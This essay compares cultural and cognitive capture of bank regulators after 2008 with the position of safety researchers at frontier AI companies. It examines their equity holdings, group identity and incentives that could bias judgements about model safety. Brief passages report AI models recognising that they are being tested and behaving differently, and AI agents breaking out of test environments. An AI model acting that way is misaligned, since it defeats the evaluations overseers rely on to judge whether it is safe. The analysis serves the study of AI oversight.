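# Cultural and cognitive capture: from bank regulators to AI safety researchers

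## How the 2008 crisis produced a theory of capture without bribery

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. From the 1970s, economists mostly explained it by self-interest, with officials doing favours for firms that could reward them. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a number of writers decided that self-interest could not fully explain it, because many of the officials who had loosened the rules on American banks seemed to sincerely believe that looser rules were good for the country. In *Central banks and financial crises* (2008), the economist Willem Buiter described a central bank that had absorbed the aims and fears of Wall Street, and called the condition cognitive capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that group identity, status and personal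 relationships lead officials into that condition, and called the process cultural capture. Both wrote about banking, but researchers whom AI companies employ to look for dangers in the companies' own products may also come to share their employer's view of those dangers.

### Capture as a purchase

The older theory usually starts from "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote Stigler's claim that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The theory treats policy as a good for sale and the industry as its most likely buyer. The industry's firms organise because they are few and each has a great deal at stake, while the public is too numerous, and each member's stake too small, for it to do the same. Firms need not offer bribes,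 and Kwak lists more common forms of influence: an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its funds, firms may support legislators who then press the agency through oversight committees, and an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. These are all forms of material capture, in which an industry gets favourable decisions by serving the self-interest of its overseers.

After 2008, commentators on the left and the right found capture nearly everywhere. Carpenter and Moss thought that most of them were confusing plausibility with proof, and they wrote a definition meant to be hard to satisfy. They define regulatory capture as the result or process by which regulation, in statute or in application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards that of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges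 capture must therefore give an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Intent is the hardest requirement to meet. An industry can benefit from a regulation by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the firms. Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll saw a danger in this, because every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common.

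They also grade capture by the harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency replaced entirely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. They made this distinction because earlier writers had often gone straight from finding capture to demanding deregulation. They acknowledge an odd consequence of grading by harm rather than motive. A regulator who cares only about the industry's interests may still count as weakly captured if the rules do the public some net good.

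### Two decisions of a bank regulator

Kwak wanted to explain the regulator's state of mind, and he began with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the primary federal regulator of national banks. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over her credit card's late fees, which she said broke Californian law. Federal law allows a national bank to charge interest under the rules of its home state, and Citibank had placed its credit card subsidiary in South Dakota because the state's rules were favourable. The courts therefore had to decide whether a late fee is a kind of interest. While they were still considering the question, the OCC proposed a regulation that defined late fees as interest. Twenty-five states and several consumer organisations supported Smiley at the Supreme Court, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported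 Citibank. The Court acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the regulation but still deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won in 1996.

Seven years later the OCC proposed two rules that would let federal law override state law over a wider range of banking business. It received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, and opponents were the majority in every category of correspondent except a residual group from the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the override.

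Other agencies moved in the same direction. All four main federal banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements on structured financial products, so that banks could expand their securitisation business without holding much capital against it. The Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks calculate their net capital with their own models, and barely used the oversight powers it received in exchange.

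Kwak does not admire these decisions, but he thinks it would be hard to prove that they were plain capture, because a bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad when it was made. He compares them to a football team's failed gamble on fourth down, which may still have been the right call. (He does not himself believe the crisis was a freak accident.) He also finds that many of the policies lay within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time. On late fees, for example, a bank that can charge the customers who pay late need not recover the cost of lateness by raising everyone's interest rate, and a bank that can ignore fifty different sets of fee rules can lend more cheaply. Twenty-five states rejected that argument, but an official could accept it without being corrupt. The OCC might even have reached its position purely by interpreting the statute, with no view about the public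 interest.

Some of what the agencies did is much harder to excuse. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and depended on their fees, seems to have courted "customers" by promising lax oversight, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an infusion of capital to look sounder than it was. Material capture explains this conduct well enough. It explains the OCC's decisions less well, and the general direction of policy even less well, because it implies that official reasoning was a cover for gain, when many officials seem to have meant what they said. Kwak accepts that they had something to gain, and calls the revolving door between the agencies and the banks "well-oiled", but he argues that it leaves too much unexplained.

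Honest error is also an incomplete explanation. Mistakes made independently by many people on many questions should go in different directions, but these tended to favour the banks. A single mistaken theory shared across the agencies could have biased all their errors the same way, and the doctrine that financial markets are efficient and self-correcting is a plausible candidate. But plenty of people outside the agencies contested that doctrine, so it remains to be explained why so many of the officials whose job was to restrain the banks accepted it.

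### Buiter at Jackson Hole

Buiter had an answer before the crisis reached its worst. A former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and by then a professor at the London School of Economics, he had been working on a critique of the central banks since 2007. In May 2008 he took a much expanded version of his 2007 paper (Buiter, 2008) to a conference that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had helped to organise. *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, called it puzzling that his talk of "cognitive regulatory capture" had gone unnoticed even at that conference.

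People noticed in August, when Buiter repeated the charge at the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. His paper ran to 141 pages, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008). Part of his evidence was that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points since August 2007. It made 0.75 points of that cut at an unscheduled meeting on 21 January 2008, when, in his view, the only news was a fall in European share prices and the fear that it would spread to New York. He noted that the fall might have come from one French bank unwinding a single trader's positions.

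The rest concerned the terms of the Fed's lending. One of its new emergency facilities let securities dealers borrow Treasury securities against much less liquid assets. The dealer's own clearing bank valued those assets, and it had every reason to value them generously. In March 2008 the Fed had also put up $29 billion for the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, secured on $30 billion of its worst assets. JPMorgan Chase, the buyer, stood to lose only the first $1 billion. Buiter accepted emergency lending in principle and granted that the Fed had done many things right in dealing with the immediate shortage of cash. But he argued that in each case it had chosen terms that rewarded recklessness, when better terms were available and evident at the time. His explanation was that "the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears".

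Buiter distinguished this from Stigler's kind of capture. In his account, nobody had bought, blackmailed or bribed the Fed, but its officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the financiers they supervised. He said he preferred an explanation from social psychology and the behaviour of small groups to the usual one based on concentrated and diffuse interests. He did not develop that explanation, and the metaphor of osmosis does not explain how officials absorbed the financiers' outlook.

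His evidence was also weaker than his tone. He conceded the main difficulty, which is that a central bank that cuts rates when shares fall may care about shareholders or about the spending and investment that falling shares depress, and the cut looks the same either way. He judged the Fed's cuts too large to be explained by concern for the economy, but other economists could disagree about that. He also relied on a comparison of three central banks in one bad year, which is too small a sample to support much. The Fed supervised banks while the European Central Bank and the Bank of England did not, which would account for its being the closest of the three to its financiers. Yet he also thought it quite likely that the European Central Bank had lent against overpriced collateral, and it had no supervisors to be captured in this way.

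The suspicion was more than a century old. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to push to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they had.

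The discussant at Jackson Hole was Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Fed. His commentary *Central Banks and Financial Crises* (2008) credited Buiter with nerve for speaking with the Fed's rate-setting committee inside and "black bears on the outside". Blinder observed that the financial community had praised the Fed's handling of the crisis, and that Buiter counted this praise as a symptom of capture. He then told a story, which Credit Writedowns' *Ben Bernanke* (2008) reproduces from the *Wall Street Journal*. A little Dutch boy sees a leak in a dike and is about to plug it with his finger when he remembers his lesson on moral hazard, the tendency of rescues to encourage carelessness. He reasons that the builders did shoddy work and that the townspeople should not have settled on a flood plain. He walks on, the dike bursts, and everyone drowns, including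 the boy. In the other version, which Blinder said was going around the Fed, the boy keeps his finger in the hole until help arrives, and the foolish people behind the dike survive.

Blinder's story has real force against any theory of capture because it defends the Fed's decision on its merits. If plugging the leak was right, there is no error for Wall Street's influence to explain. But the story leaves out the price the Fed charged for its help, which was largely what Buiter had complained about. In the revised paper, Buiter thanked Blinder for showing that one can be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance of the issues". That version is dated 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers failed.

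The Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* blog as saying that few of those present seemed to agree with Buiter. This cold reception from a room of central bankers doesn't show whether he was right about them, since one would expect it equally either way.

### From a label to a mechanism

The idea still spread, including to people with no obvious grudge against regulators. Adair Turner, himself a regulator as chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, spoke of "cognitive capture" to the staff of the American inquiry into the crisis in 2010. He meant the habit of solving problems together with a bank when the job was to enforce the rules on it. In the same year *13 Bankers*, a book by the economist Simon Johnson and Kwak on the political power of Wall Street, argued that the belief in unfettered finance had become a form of "cultural capital",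 an idea that people take up partly for the prestige it confers. This suggests why a regulator might want to hold the banker's view, in addition to absorbing it by osmosis from hearing it every day.

Kwak worked the suggestion into a theory in 2014, in a chapter for the volume that Carpenter and Moss edited. He proposed three mechanisms, each with experiments behind it from psychology and economics:

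- **Identity:** regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group.
- **Status:** they are more likely to adopt it when it comes from people they regard as standing above them, whether socially, economically or intellectually.
- **Relationships:** they are more likely to adopt it when it comes from people in their own social networks.

The three often occur together. In his example, an agency employee meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, she earns several times what he does, and their children may attend the same school. But any one of the three can also have an effect on its own. A man who thinks of himself as a civil servant and distrusts everything the lawyer's client stands for may still want to avoid an awkward conversation at the school gate.

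Cultural capture doesn't replace material motives, and Kwak thinks it often reinforces them. Few officials could accept seeing themselves as trading favours for a future salary, but one who believes that free markets are good for ordinary people can side with the industry and protect his job prospects without discomfort. Later critics of the Fed have also combined shared beliefs with material motives. In an article on Kevin Warsh's nomination to chair the Fed, ProMarket describes an "epistemological capture" of the institution by Wall Street. It cites as evidence the ethics waiver that allowed Warsh, as a Fed governor in 2008, to negotiate with his former employer, Morgan Stanley. This is evidence of a shared outlook only if we already know that his career and the waiver were not enough to explain the capture by themselves.

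An official who sides with an industry for gain will change sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the industry's view as his own should be harder to sway. A higher bid won't easily move him because he isn't acting for gain, and even a good argument may fail because he often cannot say where the view came from. Kwak concludes that cultural capture is less reliable for an industry than capture through material gain but may last longer. He also expects it to matter more where the law makes bribery and similar practices difficult.

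He claimed less for the theory than many who have since borrowed the phrase. He wrote that cultural capture does not necessarily meet the strict definition of capture set by his editors, Carpenter and Moss. A bank that sets out to make its supervisors feel like colleagues meets the requirement of intent. But the same pressures can operate without anyone planning them, and the industry's position may be a fair reading of the public interest. When both are true, two of the definition's three requirements are missing, and what remains may be influence that falls short of control.

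Kwak did not call cultural capture the sole or primary reason why deregulation triumphed in Washington. Academic finance, at least in its popular form, seemed to justify free financial markets, and conservative think tanks and media outlets promoted them. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who had favoured looser rules long before they met the bankers they would oversee. In Kwak's view, cultural capture "is likely to have lent a helping hand". He acknowledged that people have always deferred to status and gone easy on their friends, so these habits alone cannot explain why policy changed when it did. But he argued that conditions had made them stronger. Finance had grown too complicated for many officials to judge proposals on the merits, so they relied on people they trusted, and bankers' pay had risen far above officials' pay. This argument is reasonable, but it shows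 only what we would expect to have happened, and Kwak accepted that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where overseers resemble the people they oversee and mix with them socially, where the industry has high standing and a social purpose that overseers can identify with, and where the questions are so technical that it is unclear who benefits from each answer. He was writing about government agencies, but an overseer need not be a public official for these conditions to apply.

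Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. Each company concedes that what it is building may be dangerous, so it has to justify building it at the pace it has chosen. The claims it makes to do so can be called the employer's outlook. When safety staff share that outlook, it may be because the arguments for it are good. The company may have hired people who already agreed, or the people who disagreed may have left. Salaries and shares may have swayed the staff, as Stigler would have expected. Or the staff may have adopted the views of people they liked, admired and counted as their own, as Kwak thought bank regulators had. The question is how much of the agreement this last explanation can account for beyond the others.

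## How a safety researcher's position differs from a bank supervisor's

Nobody can tell whether safety staff have adopted their employer's outlook without a statement of it precise enough to be wrong. Anthropic has supplied the fullest recent material for one, because it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and first had to explain itself to investors in a prospectus. OpenAI filed for a listing in June, but confidentially, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it will not go ahead while safety risks are mounting. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and issues no prospectus of its own. An outlook drawn from Anthropic's prospectus and conduct is Anthropic's first of all, and the other companies might word parts of it differently. It comes down to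 five claims:

1. A company that takes the dangers seriously should be among those building the most capable models.
2. Making AI safer requires more powerful AI, so nobody can do the work properly from behind the frontier.
3. A company that slowed down alone would achieve little, because its rivals would carry on.
4. The company's present safety methods are good enough for the next model it means to release.
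5. Until governments or the whole industry agree on something stricter, the company's own commitments, and the people who run it, are safeguard enough.

Anthropic tells investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company", and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads this as suggesting that the company is best placed to deal with the risks. Whether a careful company should be at the frontier depends on whether being there restrains its rivals more than it spurs them on. Anthropic's own history shows that restraint is hard to keep up. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 blog post, says the company stated many times at its founding that it did not want to feed an arms race. Three years later, many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model.

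Anthropic also contends that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, calls this the central paradox of the company's vision. One rough test is how much of its computing power goes to safety. Anthropic has said that safety used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is not much for a company that justifies powerful models by the needs of safety work. But one week is a small sample, and some safety research needs a capable model more than a lot of computing power.

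The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down ("pace the frontier") by itself. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any further steps to be industry-wide. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown in September. The belief that a lone pause is useless is hard to refute while nobody pauses. But if it is true, OpenAI's rivals should have carried on as before when OpenAI held back a new model in September after poor results in safety evaluations, and anyone can check whether they did.

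By releasing a model, a company implicitly claims that its safety methods are adequate for it. Anthropic does not state this claim to investors about its next model. In its prospectus, it concedes that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which the company calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that models sometimes develop abilities in training that nobody notices until after release. Since July, AI agents from the leading companies have also repeatedly broken out of their test environments. These are reasons to doubt the claim, but the admissions are poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic doubts it, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later sue them for failing to disclose them.

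Anthropic does not quite say that its own commitments are enough, and Amodei's call for a slowdown implies that they may not always be. But the company is set up as if they are enough for now. Ordinary shareholders have no voice in how it is run, which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can even overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the directors. The test of this arrangement is whether the company keeps its commitments when doing so is expensive.

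A researcher can hold some of these beliefs and reject others. Many people who join a frontier AI company probably already believe that careful people should be at the frontier and that a pause by one company alone would fail, since otherwise they would have had little reason to apply. Their agreement on those points is therefore little evidence of how the job has changed them. But safety staff are there to judge whether present methods are adequate, so the most worrying sign of capture would be their answer to that question moving towards the company's without new evidence.

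### Employees, evaluators and officials

A safety researcher at an AI company works for that company, whereas a bank supervisor works for a public agency under a statute that sets out the agency's purpose. The supervisor can demand changes that the bank does not want to make, and American conflict-of-interest rules bar examiners from owning shares in the banks they examine. The main regulator of a large bank usually stations a group of examiners on the premises, however, and this closeness can blur the separation. Kwak describes a visit to one big institution in 2010 by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive from another office introduced himself to an examiner from the bank's regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, and the examiner replied, "No, I'm one of you."

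The company hires its safety staff, pays them and can dismiss them. It decides how much computing power they get and which of their findings it publishes. Management grants their powers, which may include a say over releases, and can take them back. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. That gives a worried researcher there an argument to use in a meeting, but it does not entitle her to win or make her the public's representative.

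Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture does not cover a company's safety staff, who make no regulations for anyone to divert. They also never promised to be independent of the company, and an employee does not wrong anybody merely by agreeing with her employer. But when a company cites its safety staff's work to assure customers and officials that a model is fit to release, the assurance is worth something only if the staff could have reached the opposite conclusion. The word "capture" therefore applies to them in a narrower sense. A safety researcher is cognitively captured if her judgement of a danger has moved towards her employer's for reasons other than evidence and argument, whether or not anyone intended it.

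Outside evaluators do promise some independence, because they offer their findings as a check on the company. If they stop being a check, it is fair to call that capture. They still need the company's cooperation to see the model at all, and academics among them may have further ties. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies sponsor the leading conferences on algorithmic harms, support doctoral programmes, and pay high salaries to scholars who go on publishing under their university's name. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer says that a company can support people whose sincere convictions already suit it, rather than paying anyone to change their mind. Evaluators who owe their position to this kind of support would agree with the company because it selected people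 who already shared its views, not because it converted them.

Government testers are most like bank supervisors, because the state pays them and they serve the public. But they may lack a supervisor's power to compel. Where companies submit models voluntarily, a tester who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and Buiter's worry about the Fed applies with few changes. Stigler's kind of explanation also applies most simply here, since a tester may hope for a job at the company, which would come with shares.

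### Kwak's five conditions

The conditions that Kwak thought favoured cultural capture are most useful for comparing one industry and its regulator with another, and they give odd results when the overseer is an employee of the company being overseen.

Regulators and bankers in American finance were already much alike. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists, and Kwak concluded that regulators and bankers were the same people at different points in their careers. Safety staff and the colleagues who build the models are even more alike, because they are the same kind of people at the same point in their careers. At Anthropic the resemblance includes the leadership, because researchers who left OpenAI out of concern for safety founded the company in 2021. A boss who describes the danger as vividly as a researcher does is harder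 for that researcher to distrust than one who laughs at it.

Banks could present cheaper credit and efficient markets as their social purpose, while Anthropic presents the good of humanity as its own. The Los Angeles Times found the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus, along with a warning that the company cannot promise to achieve it. A bank examiner has to set aside some of her own purpose to adopt the bank's, but a safety researcher may have joined the company because of its declared purpose. The researcher's commitment to that purpose can also work against the company. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and expect themselves to act on them. People who joined a company to make AI safe may likewise press it to do what it said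 it would.

Bankers had higher status than the officials who supervised them. The gap is smaller among employees of an AI company, because safety staff share in the company's money and prestige, though founders and leading researchers still have higher status than everyone else. Officials who deal with AI companies still face the full gap. Status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one interviewee described elected officials who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

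Safety researchers employed by an AI company meet the condition of having many social connections almost by definition. They have lunch with the people whose models they test. Outside evaluators and government testers come from the same small field, so they probably also have old colleagues at the company. One of Kwak's examples of such connections is the federal office that inspected offshore drilling from Lake Charles, Louisiana. Almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and some had been friends with the people there all their lives.

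Technical complexity affects safety staff differently than it affected bank regulators. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the banks' new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and an untested theory backed by famous economists. Safety staff can follow the mathematics, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a safe AI model from one that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. More expertise does not settle that question, so a researcher may still rely on the opinion of people she trusts. It is easier to see who benefits from each answer, because the company gains from releasing a model on time.

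In-house safety staff therefore meet most of the conditions, and several of them more fully than bank examiners did. This is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because almost any employee resembles her colleagues, knows them well and approves of the firm's purpose. We can't use the conditions to distinguish safety staff from marketing staff, as we can with bank and environmental regulators. They are more useful for comparing outside evaluators and government testers, some of whom are much closer to the companies than others.

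### How pay can shape belief

Kwak linked self-interest to sincere belief through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. To explain the mechanism, he cited a 1982 paper by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens. "The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance" is about people in dangerous jobs. It assumes that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them. It also assumes that they have some control over their beliefs, for instance by choosing which information to look at, and that a belief tends to persist once chosen.

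Suppose a worker takes a hazardous job. Living in fear is unpleasant, so he persuades himself that the job is safe. Later he can buy safety equipment that is well worth its price, but he turns it down because he no longer thinks he needs it. In the model, he deceives himself only if the relief from fear outweighs the expected loss from that bad decision.

A safety researcher who takes a job at a company that says its product might cause a catastrophe will sleep better if she believes that present methods can contain it. The factory worker's self-deception has a limit, because he will suffer the accident himself. If the researcher is wrong, nearly all the harm falls on other people, and her own share of it depends very little on what she alone believes. A comforting belief therefore adds less to her own risk than to his. But the theory does not predict how she will resolve the conflict. She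 could resign, or she could keep her fears and decide that the company is less dangerous with her than without her, which may be true. Pay matters because she would have to give it up if she resigned.

Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman described a slower process, which they called moral seduction, in a 2006 article about auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Dissonance begins when a person feels a conflict, but moral seduction works best on someone who feels none. An auditor owes the public an honest opinion of a company's accounts, but the company pays her and can replace her. In their account, she seldom decides to cheat. When an entry is ambiguous, she looks harder for reasons to accept it than for reasons to object, because it would be convenient if the client were right. The next doubtful entry resembles the one she passed last year. The pressures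 build up gradually, and she still feels independent because she has never done anything that seemed dishonest to her.

Many safety test results can be read in two ways. Someone has to decide whether two failures in a hundred runs are noise, or whether a model refused a dangerous request only because it recognised the test. A researcher whose colleagues are waiting to release the model has a reason to prefer the reassuring answer, and may be able to cite the decision on the previous model as a precedent.

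Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, but nearly all Anthropic employees own shares in Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate, reported by CNN, that about 5,100 of some 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million in shares, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. The estimate is based on data from a marketplace for private shares and covers the whole staff, so the safety staff's holdings could be higher or lower. The value of these holdings can also change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. An employee with $10 million in shares at the opening price had lost more than $2 million by the end of the third day of trading.

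A researcher at Anthropic could not have removed her conflict of interest by selling all her shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days. This rule lets executives discuss sensitive matters with staff without tempting anyone to trade on what they hear. But a researcher who finds something alarming in a model will probably still own shares in the company while she decides how serious it is.

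Both companies had let staff sell shares before any listing. In February 2026 Anthropic lined up outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees with at least 12 months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. At OpenAI, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI itself bought back roughly $7 billion more in 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

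About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a programme for donating shares. People who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion. The seven founders have promised 80% of their own equity, though the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus.

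The company's donation match may make employees who are giving their money away care more about the share price. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares might pledge half, and with the match her $5 million becomes $20 million for charity. If the price then falls by a tenth, she loses $500,000 of her own money and her causes lose $2 million. She may well mind the second loss more, and wanting a charity to prosper does not feel like a conflict of interest. If the charity works on AI safety, a high share price can seem good for safety.

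Equity may matter less than these sums imply. One researcher's opinion rarely moves the share price, so even a purely selfish researcher who holds shares gains almost nothing by slanting it. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can also afford to resign, which many bank examiners cannot. These are good arguments against the idea that safety staff knowingly slant their findings for profit. They are weaker against the idea that dissonance and moral seduction bias them, since a person can find a belief uncomfortable without expecting it to affect the share price.

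Whatever effect equity has, it makes a purely cultural explanation much harder to isolate. At a bank regulator, one could at least in principle find officials who have no wish to work for a bank and see whether they side with the banks anyway. At Anthropic, if the estimate is right, only about one employee in 25 has $1 million or less in shares, so hardly anyone inside the company could serve as a comparison. Comparing staff by length of service does not help, because the longest-serving are likely to own the most shares, get the better match on their donations, have had the most time to make friends, and have stayed when others left. If they agree with the company more than newcomers do, the cause could be financial interest, as Stigler would have predicted, culture, as Kwak would have, or the departure of dissenters. Outside evaluators and government testers who own no shares offer a cleaner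 test. Google DeepMind's staff might offer another, since Alphabet's share price depends on much besides its AI models.

### What researchers have studied so far

Most research on capture in AI concerns governments. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the extent of companies' influence. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so anyone alleging capture in AI has the same trouble defining the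 public interest that Kwak had in finance.

None of them suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with banks. This is some evidence against cultural capture in government, but the study is early. America, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so few regulators had long experience of the industry. Outsiders also find it harder to notice a change in whom regulators identify with than a lobbying campaign.

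Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and marked 249 instances. The most common kinds involved framing public debate and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously, and companies and politicians often justified them by saying that regulation stifles innovation. The total depends on what journalists chose to report and on what the researchers classed as capture. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

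Neither team asked what people inside the companies believe, and there seems to be no published study that follows safety staff from the day they join to see whether and why their views change. A 2024 Interconnects post asserted that a company's employees mirror their leaders even if they do not realise it. Kwak's theory would predict something similar, but the post gives no evidence for its claim.

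## Group identity and whose arguments are trusted

Group identity is the first of Kwak's three mechanisms. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied in the laboratory how people favour members of their own group, and researchers in the Netherlands have looked for the same tendency among working bank supervisors. Any claim about AI safety staff is an inference from these two lines of research.

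### Favouritism between strangers

Henri Tajfel, the psychologist who founded social identity theory, defined a social identity as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from knowing they belong to a group, together with the value and emotion they attach to it. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, describe it as thinking of oneself as "we" rather than "I". Everyone has several such identities. For example, a woman may be an economist, a Catholic and a civil servant, and according to the theory her behavior depends on which one the situation brings to mind. She then tends to act as she thinks a typical member of that group would, and to see outsiders as less like her and less trustworthy.

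Tajfel wanted to know how little it took to produce favouritism. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1971, Bristol schoolboys said which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they preferred. The experimenters then put each boy in a Klee or Kandinsky group at random, but told him that the choice was based on his answers. Each boy divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their numbers and groups, and could not give himself anything. The boys still tended to favour their own group, and sometimes gave it less than they could have when this left the other group with even less. Psychologists call such groups minimal because the members share only a label.

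Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li used the same two painters in "Group Identity and Social Preferences" (2009), one of the experiments that Kwak relies on. Participants made choices that affected their own earnings and those of a partner, who was sometimes from their own group and sometimes from the other. When the partner was from their own group, participants who were earning more than the partner showed 47% more concern for the partner's earnings, and those who were earning less showed 93% less envy. Participants were also 19% more likely to reward a fellow member for good behaviour and 13% less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. The reduced punishment is the most relevant to oversight, although it is the smallest of these effects.

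Real groups are harder to study, because people usually choose them and may have been alike before joining. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier avoided this problem in 2006 by studying trainee officers in the Swiss army, which had assigned them to platoons at random. After about three weeks, the trainees played a game in which each could do better by not cooperating. They cooperated more with members of their own platoon than with members of other platoons, and Kwak takes this as evidence that group membership alone makes people more trusting and more trustworthy. A few weeks of shared training were enough to produce the effect, at least among people who also lived and worked together.

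These experiments measure generosity and cooperation, whereas Kwak's theory depends on people believing their own group more readily. *Identity and political corruption* (Cubel, Papadopoulou and Sánchez-Pagés, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In its experiment, a politician either invested in a public project, which might fail through bad luck, or kept the money. Voters saw only whether the project had succeeded. After a failure, they approved of politicians from their own arbitrary group significantly more often than those from the other group, partly because they thought their own group's politicians were more honest.

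An example with invented numbers shows how much a belief about who is reliable can matter. A reviewer thinks a fault in a model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. A colleague tells her it is harmless, and an outside evaluator tells her it is dangerous. If she expects each of them to be right three times in four, their opinions cancel out and she still puts the chance that it is harmless at 50%. If she expects her colleague to be right nine times in ten and the outsider only six times in ten, she will put that chance at about 86%. In both cases she has weighed the opinions correctly, given what she believes about the two people.

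The colleague may deserve the extra trust, since he probably knows the model better. Trusting one's own group becomes a bias only when the trust exceeds the group's reliability. The reviewer can't easily tell whether it does, because she rarely learns which of the two was right.

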